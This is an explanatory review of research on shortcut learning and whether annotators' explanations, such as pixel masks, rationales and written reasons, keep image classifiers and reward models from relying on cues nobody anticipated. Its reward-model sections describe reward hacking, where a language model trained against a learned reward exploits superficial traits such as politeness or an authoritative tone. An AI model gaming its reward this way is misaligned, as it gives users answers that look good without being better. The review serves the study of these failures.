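# Whether human explanations can rule out shortcuts that annotators did not anticipate

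## How human explanations are used in training, and what it means to anticipate a shortcut

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, but it can often reproduce the labels using something other than what they describe. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from almost perfectly, for instance by a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make a decent guess about whether a patient had it from the hospital alone.

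The token is a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. A model that relies on it fails when the correlation breaks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives a more formal definition. People pick out the input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious. The definition therefore depends on human judgement. In the survey's running example, a model sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind the bird is relevant if the task is to classify the bird by its habitat, but not if the task is to classify it by its body. The pictures and labels alone do not show which task people intended.

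Explanations are an attempt to settle it. An explanation, or rationale, is anything an annotator supplies beyond the label to say why the label applies, such as marked pixels or words, a written reason, or a list of criteria. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines explanations as answers to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" Training a model on these answers as well as on the labels is called explanation supervision. The worry is that annotators who hadn't noticed the metal token would not have mentioned it in their explanations.

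### Reward models and preference pairs

Developers of language models face the same problem with a different kind of label. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a record of which answer was preferred. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give any answer a single number, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, set out along with its training objective. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

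P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scoring function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The formula does not restrict what r can respond to. Suppose that some answers open by thanking the user, and that annotators chose the answer with the thank-you in 60% of the pairs where only one answer had it. If nothing else in the scoring function accounts for the excess over 50%, the best fit gives the thank-you a fixed bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The bonus is the same whether annotators liked being thanked or the more knowledgeable writers happened to be polite. Any feature that separates chosen from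 rejected answers, beyond what the score already reflects, can earn reward in this way.

A bonus of 0.41 will rarely lift a bad answer above a good one, but it matters in the next stage, when a language model in training can get it on every answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes how optimisation concentrates on traits that are easy to produce and consistently won approval during training, such as an authoritative tone.

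### Four ways to use an explanation

One approach, used in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), is to add a term to the training loss that grows with the model's sensitivity to the parts of each input that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. These marks are exclusion explanations, which identify features the model must not use. Ross and his co-authors also considered increasing sensitivity to the relevant parts, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be.

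Other methods restrict the model to what an annotator marks as relevant. Such marks go back at least to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), in which annotators highlighted the evidence for each label. These marks are inclusion explanations, which identify the features that should count and leave the rest unmentioned. The rationale models in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) apply the restriction strictly, selecting a portion of the text and predicting from that portion. Tao and Shokri (2025) use a less strict method in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. They blank out everything in an image except the marked region, then train the network so that its internal features for the whole image resemble those for the blanked-out one.

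A language model can also write the explanation itself. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains models to generate a free-text explanation as well as an answer. In one arrangement that Hase and Bansal describe, the model generates the explanation first and conditions on it when predicting the label. The hope is that a label predicted after a sound explanation will agree with it. However, the model usually still has access to the whole input, including the shortcut, and nothing in the arrangement stops the shortcut from influencing the explanation and, through it, the label.

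With a reward model, developers can supply the reasons behind each choice, or a list of criteria against which to score the answers. Reasons can serve as inputs or as extra things to predict. Just and colleagues take the latter route, splitting the joint probability of a choice and its reason into two factors:

P(choice, reason) = P(choice) × P(reason given choice)

The training loss has one term for predicting the choice and another for producing the reason. The method is close to the case at issue but does not quite match it, because a language model wrote the reasons and because it trains the answering model directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. A list of criteria can instead split the single verdict "better" into questions about accuracy, relevance and so on, each scored separately.

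### The argument, and where it can fail

The claim that explanations protect only against shortcuts somebody foresaw rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Labels alone leave open which of the features that predict them a model will use.
2. Explanations narrow the choice only through the features they mention.
3. Annotators mention only features they have thought of.
4. Therefore, where no annotator thought of a shortcut, a model trained with explanations is as free to use it as a model trained on labels alone.

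Few dispute that labels leave open which feature a model will use. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which each shape appears only in certain corners of the picture and the moons are smaller. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each give the right answer on the training pictures and on any test pictures made the same way.

The premise that explanations work only through what they mention is weak, because whether it holds depends on the kind of explanation. It holds almost exactly for exclusion explanations. In the method of Ross and colleagues, if nobody marks anything, the penalty is zero and the model trains on labels as usual. If annotators mark a watermark but overlook a metal token, the penalty covers the watermark but not the token. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that most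 work of this sort assumes people have fully annotated the shortcut features, which is the assumption in question here.

Inclusion explanations, by contrast, can rule out a shortcut the annotator did not anticipate, provided that training treats everything left unmarked as excluded. One of Tao and Shokri's tasks is to distinguish two species of blue bird that look alike except for the size of their beaks, and the explanation is a small square around the beak. Suppose a photographer's signature appeared in the corner of every picture of one species. The square would leave out the signature even if the annotator never noticed it.

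But a method may reward attention to the beak without forbidding attention to the signature, and then the model can use both. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that rewarding right reasons does not necessarily remove a shortcut's influence. Even forbidding attention outside the marked region does not exclude a cue inside it, such as a difference in camera sharpness that affects the whole image, including the beak. Answers from a language model are harder still to restrict, because many of their features, such as politeness, run through the whole answer, and an annotator cannot put a box around them as they can with a beak. A written criterion such as "helpful" does not mention politeness, but it does not exclude it either, since a polite answer may strike the grader as more helpful.

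The distinction between the two kinds of explanation is also less clear in practice. "Ignore the background" is an exclusion explanation, but it covers thousands of objects that nobody listed, and it is nearly equivalent to "look only at the bird". The argument applies most strongly when annotators exclude features one at a time.

Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to give the right reason for a label or the wrong one. Friedrich and colleagues argue that the right reason is harder to know, partly because the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part. Tao and Shokri argue that giving the right reason is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different stages. In the interactive methods that Friedrich and colleagues study, the model displays what it relied on, and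 a user can easily point out a mistake. Tao and Shokri have in mind annotators working during data collection, before there is any mistake to point to. Annotators who haven't foreseen a shortcut are in that position, so Tao and Shokri's view seems more apt here, at least for tasks where a person can mark evidence sufficient for the label. A person probably couldn't mark evidence sufficient to show that one essay is better than another. Tao and Shokri also object to the other approach on the grounds that once people know about a spurious correlation, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it.

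### What "anticipate" can mean

"Anticipating" a shortcut can refer to three different abilities. The first is naming a cue beforehand, as a radiologist might by warning that scans carry hospital markings. The second is recognising a cue as irrelevant once someone points it out, which a person can do without having thought of it themselves. The third is perceiving the cue, since people cannot perceive some cues at all and can perceive others only with help.

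The argument above concerns naming a shortcut, but a family of methods depends on the much weaker requirement of recognizing one. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which the model shows which inputs drove its decision, so that a user can spot and correct a flaw even if nobody predicted it. Recognizing a shortcut can still be difficult with reward models, because people may disagree about whether a feature is irrelevant. Just and colleagues point out that one person may prefer a longer answer because it is comprehensive, while in other cases a shorter one is preferred because it is concise. Length is therefore sometimes a shortcut and sometimes part of the reason for the choice.

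Human perception limits which shortcuts annotators can name or recognise. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks use high-frequency patterns in images that are almost invisible to the human eye. An annotator could neither name such a pattern nor recognise it in the raw picture. A similar problem in text is easier to overlook because every word of an answer is visible. If a phrase appears in 55% of chosen answers and 45% of rejected ones, the difference shows up only in a count over thousands of pairs, and an annotator reads one pair at a time.

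Where a cue comes from partly determines who could have named it. Some cues are already in the data, so annotators at least have a chance to notice them. These cues may reflect the world, as when waterbirds spend their time near water, or the way someone collected the dataset, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a signature.

The annotators' own taste is a second source, and one that is harder to deal with. Annotators swayed by a confident tone are unlikely to list confidence among the things to ignore. If asked why they preferred an answer, they will probably say in good faith that it was more helpful. Replacing people with AI judges only moves the problem, because the reward signal then inherits the judging model's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues observe.

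A cue can also come from the pretrained model. A reward model typically starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, and associations from that text may bias its scores even where the preference pairs are neutral. Someone who reads only the pairs cannot see this.

Finally, a cue may become important only when a language model is trained against the reward. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and how the score for these answers depends mainly on superficial correlates of quality. Annotators could not have marked those traits in these answers because the answers did not exist when they wrote their explanations.

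Whether a known failure of a reward model was anticipated depends on three facts: when someone first named it as a risk, and who that was; when someone first measured it in a reward model or in a language model trained against one; and whether the annotators or the people running the training were told. A failure counts as anticipated only if someone specifically named it before it was measured. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, implies that something will go wrong with a learned reward, but not that the problem will involve length, flattery or any other particular trait.

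Who named the risk matters as much as when they named it. A warning in a research paper shows that a careful outsider could foresee the failure, but it can't affect an annotator's explanations unless the annotator learns of it, for example through instructions. People also notice risks they never publish, so a missing warning is weaker evidence than a dated one.

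## Image classifiers told which pixels to ignore

Exclusion explanations are easiest to test on images, because an annotator can mark exactly which pixels a classifier must not use. Experimenters can plant a shortcut in a known position and check whether the marks stopped the classifier from using it.

### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues train a network to minimise the sum of three terms:

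loss = Σ −log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum is the ordinary label loss over the training pictures. It is zero when the network gives every correct label a probability of 1. The last sum, over the network's weights θ, is weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small that does not use the explanations.

The middle term uses the annotator's marks and sums over every pixel of every picture. A is 1 if the annotator marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the input gradient, the rate at which the network's log-probabilities (summed over all possible labels) change as the pixel's value changes. Each marked pixel adds λ₁ times the square of its gradient to the loss, and unmarked pixels add nothing. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most experiments, so a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the loss. Giving a correct label a probability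 of 90% instead of 100% adds about the same amount.

The penalty discourages the model from using marked pixels but does not forbid it, because people's marks may be imprecise. The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers would normally pick the value that performs best on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this favours a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label term and the explanation term are of similar size.

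Ross and colleagues' main image experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They added a grey patch of 4×4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the patch's shade revealed the digit, starting at 255 for a 0 and dropping by 25 for each successive digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without patches, the network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. With patches, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When they masked the patches, test accuracy returned to that of the network trained without them.

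The people who drew the masks had also planted the patches, so the masks were perfect. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can remove a shortcut once somebody knows where it is, which is the favourable case.

Annotators don't have to mark every picture. In a toy dataset of 5×5-pixel pictures, two rules fitted the labels, and ordinary training always produced a network that used the one about the corner pixels. Masking the corners in about 5% of the pictures switched the network to the other rule. Only 50 masked pictures (0.2%) were needed when every training batch included some of them. An annotator who notices a cue can therefore remove it by marking a small share of the pictures, at least in a toy case, but noticing the cue is the hard part.

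### Training successive models when there are no masks

For cases where nobody knows the right reasons, Ross and colleagues propose "find-another-explanation". They train a first model without masks and compute its input gradients. In each image, they mask the pixels with the largest gradients (often those at 67% or more of the maximum) and train a second model under those masks. They train a third model under the masks from both earlier rounds, and continue this way until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

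One extra round of training brought test accuracy on the decoy digits back to normal. The first model had relied mostly on the patch, so masking the pixels it relied on masked the patch, even though nobody had pointed it out. Something similar happened when Ross and colleagues added four irrelevant flower measurements to each record in a set of tumour data. The first model depended on these measurements, and later models did better on test records without them.

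Ross and colleagues leave a domain expert to choose among the models, and they only hope that at least one is right for the right reasons. Training accuracy can't guide the choice, because the model that used the patches was nearly perfect in training. Test accuracy helps only if the expert already has test pictures in which the shortcut fails. The procedure also steers later models away from good features as well as bad ones. If the first model relies on the digit itself, the procedure pushes the next one towards the patch. In the last rounds on the decoy digits, some models did begin to use the patches again.

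Some cues are harder for the expert to judge than others. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian ones treated the number "13" as evidence for Christianity and "edu" as evidence for atheism. A reviewer could reject both at a glance without having anticipated them. The classifier also treated the word "freedom" as evidence for atheism, an association that Ross and colleagues call debatable.

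### The agar behind the leaves

Plant scientists had to make this kind of judgement on real data in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). The networks had to tell healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Discs cut from the leaves lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. Cameras recorded them in ordinary colour and in hyperspectral images, which cover many more wavelengths. A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. This looked too good, because only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

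Schramowski and colleagues then produced heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction and grouped the heatmaps by similarity. For healthy samples the network relied on large areas of the leaf, but for infected ones it relied on the agar, even where the leaf had obvious spots. Reflectance measurements confirmed that the agar under infected discs differed from the agar under healthy ones.

A plant physiologist studied the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. This rule also covers any cue outside the leaf that she had not noticed. Schramowski and colleagues simulated the rest of the exchange by turning this single judgement into a mask for every image. They retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Features in that layer still correspond to places in the picture.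 Accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%, and for infected samples the network now often relied on the spots.

No test images were free of the shortcut, so some were made by overwriting the background with a constant. When the constant was the average background value, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When it was the average value of the whole image, the original network fell to 50%, which is chance level, and the corrected one scored 82%.

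The paper reports no warning about the agar before the heatmaps revealed it, so the cue was recognisable but not anticipated. A suspiciously high score prompted the search. The network trained on ordinary colour images also used the background, but its score of 89% was less remarkable. A shortcut that added a few points on an easier task might not have prompted a search.

Schramowski and colleagues tried various settings of the penalty on the colour images, but none made the network ignore the background entirely. Their explanation is that the hyperspectral images contain good evidence of disease in the leaf tissue, mostly at wavelengths the colour images don't capture, so the network trained on them could use that evidence instead of the background.

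People do seem to mind wrong reasons when they can see them. In an online experiment with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues showed some of them a model whose predictions became perfect while the pixels it highlighted came to match the wrong rule. For these participants, the perfect predictions did not make up for the wrong explanations. But the experimenters had told them the right rule at the start, whereas in the sugar beet case only an expert could have supplied it.

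Correcting a model can also lower its test accuracy. In one set of photographs, only the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. The penalty stopped the network from relying on the tag, and test accuracy dropped from 78% to 73% because the tag still identified horses in the test pictures. A team that judged the model by accuracy alone would prefer the uncorrected version.

### Cues that have no place of their own

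Masks and heatmaps work by position, so they can't separate an object's colour or texture from the object itself. In the first example in *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), each digit has its own colour in training, but the colours no longer match in the test. A simple network scores 100% in training and 23% in the test. Its heatmap highlights the digit, as it should, so a reviewer sees nothing wrong. Masking the digit wouldn't help, because it would hide the shape along with the colour.

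Stammer and colleagues' main test, CLEVR-Hans3, uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the large cube is always grey. Scenes in another contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and in training the sphere is always metal too. The remaining class has no such planted cue. In the test scenes, the colour of the large cube and the material of the small sphere vary. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on validation scenes that shared the planted cues and 70.3% on the test scenes. Stammer and colleagues then supplied masks of the relevant objects and trained the network to match its heatmaps to them. The heatmaps improved, and test accuracy rose from 70.3% to 70.8%.

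These were inclusion explanations, so the failure isn't limited to marks showing what to ignore. But on a larger version with seven classes, the same kind of mask raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, perhaps because part of the problem there was that the network relied on the wrong objects.

Stammer and colleagues split the classifier in two so that a person could refer to colour itself. One module turns the scene into a table of each object's size, shape, colour, material and position, and another predicts the class from the table. A single instruction never to use grey, applied with the penalty from Ross and colleagues, raised accuracy on the cube-and-cylinder class from 53.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Supplying the true rule for every class raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. In each case the experimenters simulated a user who knew about the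 planted cues.

Someone has to notice grey before they can write the instruction about it. The table protects differently, because the second module receives only the table. A cue that has no column, such as a watermark, can hardly affect the prediction, even if nobody thought of it. This protection is available only where people can reduce the task to a short list of attributes, and any attribute on the list could still be a shortcut.

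Marking inputs as irrelevant with a mask cannot correct some errors. Ross and colleagues recount a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk among pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients had better outcomes in the data because they had received better care. A doctor would not mark asthma as irrelevant, because it greatly raises the risk. Ross and colleagues leave instructions about whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction to future work.

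### What happens to the cues nobody marked

Each correction so far dealt with shortcuts that somebody had already identified. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, evaluations usually check only whether the model now avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it now relies on relevant features or on another shortcut.

A small calculation illustrates why that matters. A model predicts a quantity q, which has variance 1, from a core feature, a cue *a* that an annotator has named, and a cue *b* that nobody has named. Each equals q plus independent noise of variance 1, so they are equally informative in training. Least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives each a weight of 1/4.

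In a linear model, the input gradient for a feature is its weight, so a strong enough penalty on the gradient for *a* forces its weight to zero. The other two weights rise to 1/3. If an inclusion explanation allows only the core feature, its weight becomes 1/2. The table gives the variance of the prediction error when the cues behave as in training, and when one or both stop tracking q. A cue that stops tracking q keeps the same variance but becomes independent of q.

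| Conditions | All three features | *a* barred | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only *a* stops tracking q | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only *b* stops tracking q | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Both stop tracking q | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Barring *a* helps if *a* fails, and helps a little if both *a* and *b* fail. If only *b* fails, the model does worse than if the annotator had said nothing (0.78 against 0.50), because *a*, when included, still tracks q and partly compensates for *b*'s failure. The core-only model has the same error in every case, but under training conditions that error is twice the unrestricted model's.

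In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved that removing a spurious feature from a linear regression model with more parameters than training examples can lower accuracy and can make the model more susceptible to other spurious features.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in image classifiers. The classifiers were trained on a dataset called UrbanCars to label the car in a picture as urban or country. The background matches the car type in 95% of training pictures, and so does an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Ordinary training produced 97.8% accuracy on pictures where these matches were as common as in training. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower where only the background did not match the car, 11.3 points lower where only the object did not match,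 and 68.5 points lower where neither matched.

Li and colleagues then applied GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever group of pictures the model handles worst, and labelled only the backgrounds. The loss from an unusual background shrank to 4.2 points, while the loss from an unusual object grew to 26.9. Where both were unusual, the loss shrank to 56.5. Three other methods showed the same pattern, and so did all four when they labelled the objects instead. When both shortcuts had labels, every method reduced all three losses. These experiments used labels for each picture's shortcut values rather than masks, so they apply to the gradient penalty only by analogy. But the changes have the same signs as those in the table in every row where a cue fails.

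Li and colleagues also report a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Overlaying a similar watermark on the validation pictures cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. A range of newer and larger models also lost accuracy.

The evidence that fixing one ImageNet shortcut strengthens another is weaker. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 36 points after training against reliance on texture, compared with 30 points without that training. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three pictures.

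*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of when this happens. In a simplified linear classifier, the core feature and each shortcut have a fixed weight. A feature that agrees with the correct label adds its weight to a total, one that disagrees subtracts it, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Training that neutralises a shortcut removes its weight from the total. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures, usually the one where every shortcut misleads, therefore never falls as people neutralise more shortcuts. Accuracy falls on a group where the removed shortcut agreed with the label and, without it, another shortcut that disagrees outweighs the remaining features that agree.

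This suggests that the wider gap Li and colleagues report could come from losing a cue that happened to be right, rather than from greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, which is the explanation in their title. In one version of Alavi's model, the weights of the remaining shortcuts don't change at all, and the harm comes from the lost cue. The lost cue also explains most of the added error in the three-feature example. Deleting *a* and leaving the other weights at 1/4 raises the error from 0.50 to 0.75 when *b* fails, and refitting the weights adds only 0.03 more.

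The theory also shows that unmarked shortcuts are harmless if the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, because they can't then change the answer. In the three-feature example, reducing the variance of the core feature's noise from 1 to 0.1 would nearly remove the problem. Barring *a* would then raise the error only from 0.10 to 0.11 when *b* alone failed. So a model can perform well despite unmarked shortcuts if the proper evidence is strong and easy to learn, but the annotator doesn't control whether it is.

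Alavi also tested whether protection against some shortcuts extends to others. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight planted shortcuts, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border, and training neutralised four of them. On pictures where only shortcuts from the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42 points on average. Of the 15 groups of such pictures, 11 showed significantly lower accuracy and none showed an improvement. The test was harsh because, in the four-shortcut version of the task, every shortcut was stronger than the animal's own features. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI tools drafted the proofs, though the simulations agree with them. Even so, this is close to a direct test of the claim that people get no protection against shortcuts they leave out, and the results support it.

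### Newer methods and what a person must supply

Recent methods use human input other than a mask over the bad pixels. Tao and Shokri's 2025 method needs a box around evidence sufficient to classify the image. Li and colleagues proposed a network with a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut. On UrbanCars pictures where both cues were unusual, it reduced the drop in accuracy to 5.9 points. It needs no shortcut labels, but somebody must specify the kinds of shortcut in advance.

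Another option is to edit the pictures. Schramowski and colleagues had tried this on clothing pictures with decoy patches. They added copies in which the patch was random and the label unchanged. One copy per picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, matching the gradient penalty's accuracy. Alavi extends the idea in a procedure called PEEL, where a person lists possible edits, such as a new background or a deleted watermark. PEEL keeps the edits that change the model's output most, checks a sample of the edited pictures for damage to the object, and retrains the model on the rest.

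This raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2% on photographs of land and water birds with a misleading background and watermark. The check matters because worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when training covered only the background and 5% of the edits had swapped the bird while keeping the old label.

Two methods in Alavi's comparison need no list of suspected shortcuts. ShortcutProbe, from 2025, uses class labels on held-out pictures. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% but had no effect on either of two Spawrious benchmarks. In the other method, a variant of PEEL, other AI models describe the pictures the classifier gets wrong and suggest what those pictures have in common. When this variant could choose from a library of edits built for each benchmark, it did about as well as the version with a human list. When an image generator had to make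 the edits, worst-group accuracy on the bird benchmark with two shortcuts reached only 78.9%. Across the benchmarks with known backgrounds, between 14% and 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

In a set of celebrity portraits where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, the variant correctly identified the shortcut. But the retrained classifier scored 42.8% on its worst group, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training, because no usable edit of a person's gender passed the checks.

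## Language models trained on explanations that never mention the planted cue

Ludan and colleagues tested written explanations under harder conditions than the image experiments, which protected classifiers from cues that somebody had marked or that lay outside a marked region. They planted cues in the training data after annotators had written their explanations, so no annotator could have had them in mind. One of the cues was a pattern that people can't readily see. The explanations still prevented much of the damage on some tasks, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that explanations protect only against shortcuts somebody foresaw.

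### The planted-cue experiment

Ludan and colleagues used four datasets that already came with human explanations. In CREAK, the model judges whether a claim is true. In e-SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. In ComVE, it picks the more sensible of two sentences, and in SBIC it decides whether a social media post is offensive.

The researchers planted each cue by choosing which examples to keep. Each training set had 500 examples with one label, all containing the cue, and 500 with the other label, none containing it. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where cue and label were not linked in this way. The main cues were an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a first noun in the plural, and membership of an "embedding cluster". To form the clusters, a separate model turned each text into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorted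 the lists into two groups.

Ludan and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. One learned to output only the label, while the other learned to write the human explanation and then the label. For example, the explanation for the claim that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells was that the bell is famous for the large crack in its side. On test examples, the second version wrote its own explanation before answering.

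The table shows the accuracy lost because of the planted cue, in percentage points, first without explanations, then with them. Each loss is relative to the same training method on 1,000 examples without a planted cue. A negative number is a gain.

| Cue | ComVE | CREAK | e-SNLI | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.6 → 6.2 | 23.8 → 4.8 | 21.8 → 13.0 | 28.6 → 21.6 |
| Present tense | 3.4 → 2.6 | 9.6 → 4.8 | 15.6 → 2.6 | 0.4 → −2.4 |
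| Embedding cluster | 11.4 → 5.8 | 15.0 → 6.4 | 21.0 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 3.2 |
| Plural noun | 0.2 → 1.0 | 12.0 → 7.8 | 22.6 → 3.8 | 5.0 → −5.6 |
| Average | 5.1 → 3.9 | 15.1 → 6.0 | 20.3 → 4.9 | 10.6 → 4.2 |

(The SBIC averages come from the rows above them, because the printed averages don't match those rows. The paper's running text also gives a smaller remaining loss for CREAK, 3.8 points, than its table does.)

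The most striking case is the embedding cluster on e-SNLI, a cue that no annotator could have named. The ordinary model lost 21 points when this cue was planted, and the explaining model lost none. Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between each model's predictions and the cue, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the predictions follow the cue exactly. For this cue, the correlation was 0.595 in the ordinary model and 0.147 in the explaining model. Averaged over the four cues, it fell from 0.494 to 0.179 on e-SNLI and from 0.540 to 0.232 on CREAK.

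Models trained on explanations may lose less accuracy to a planted cue partly because they start lower. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on ComVE, 2.4 on e-SNLI and 4.0 on SBIC. On e-SNLI the benefit was far larger than this drop, with average accuracy under a planted cue rising from 71.4% to 84.4%. On ComVE explanations did not raise accuracy (91.9% without them and 91.7% with them), and they did not help against the length cue. But GPT-3 had barely learned the length cue there, with a correlation of 0.134, so there was little to correct. With 4,000 training examples, the model trained without explanations relied on length more, and explanations then raised accuracy from 83.2% to 89.0%.

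### Where the protection was weak

The clearest failure in the table is the length cue on SBIC. Accuracy was barely above chance, at 50.4% without explanations and 53.4% with them. In the original data, longer posts were slightly less likely to be offensive, so a model that had learned the opposite did especially badly. The main results show the correlation with length falling only from 0.770 to 0.670. An appendix reports those two values for a run with 4,000 examples and gives 0.732 and 0.166 for 1,000, so it is unclear how much the model still relied on length. The main results and the appendix give the same accuracy figures.

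Ludan and colleagues also planted one cue specific to each dataset. On SBIC it was the "@" sign of a username, which appeared in every offensive training post and in no others. The paper's opening illustration shows an explanation helping the model avoid relying on this cue. In the full results, though, adding explanations lowered the correlation only from 0.991 to 0.915, and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3%.

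How easy a cue was to name evidently did not determine whether these explanations protected against it. They removed the damage from the embedding cluster on e-SNLI, which an annotator could not have written an instruction about, but did almost nothing about the usernames, which an annotator could easily have written an instruction to ignore.

Ludan and colleagues suggest that the model's reliance on the "@" sign was hard to reduce because the model needs to detect only one character. That can't be the whole reason, because the cue specific to e-SNLI was also simple. It was the presence of words such as "woman" and "girl" in the first sentence. With that cue, explanations cut the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. The content of the explanations may matter more. In the paper's illustration, the explanation for a harmless post is that it does not imply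 anything offensive, which restates the label, so a model can write it from the cue alone.

A cue that predicts the label perfectly is also an extreme case. On e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between the embedding cluster and the label:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 85.8% | 82.8% |
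| 0.8 | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| 1.0 | 61.4% | 79.8% |

The last row repeats a condition from the main experiment, where accuracies were about nine points higher. Individual figures are therefore noisy, but explanations raised accuracy by about 18 points both times.

With weaker cues, explanations lowered accuracy. This matters for reward models, whose shortcuts are often weak. In the earlier example, annotators favoured the answer with a thank-you 60% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.2 between the thank-you and being chosen. At that strength, the ordinary classifier hardly used the cluster (the correlation between its predictions and the cluster was 0.04), and the classifier trained on explanations used it no less (0.10).

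### Why an explanation can help without naming the cue

Ludan and colleagues offer an intuition: having to write the explanation directs the model towards features that people find relevant. The order of the output suggests how this could work in more detail. When a model writes an explanation e before its label y, the probability of the label for an input x is a sum over the explanations it might write:

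P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

The cue can influence the label directly, through the last factor, but a finished explanation usually reveals the label too. Once the model has written that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather, the sensible sentence must be the one about the swimsuit. In training, the explanation predicts the label about as well as the cue does, so the model gains less from using the cue. A good explanation may strengthen the proper evidence until it outweighs the cue, as in Alavi's theory.

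The cue can also influence which explanation the model writes, but most words in an explanation depend on what the input is about. A plural first noun, for example, doesn't help a model produce the word "snowsuit". Training on the explanation therefore keeps rewarding the model for using the input's meaning, even after the cue has made the label easy to predict. This protection fails when the explanation is a stock phrase that follows from the label, as on SBIC.

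If this account is right, the premise that explanations work only by restricting the permitted features is too strong. These were loosely inclusion explanations. They stated relevant content without forbidding anything, so the model could still use the cue, but the cue was less useful to it.

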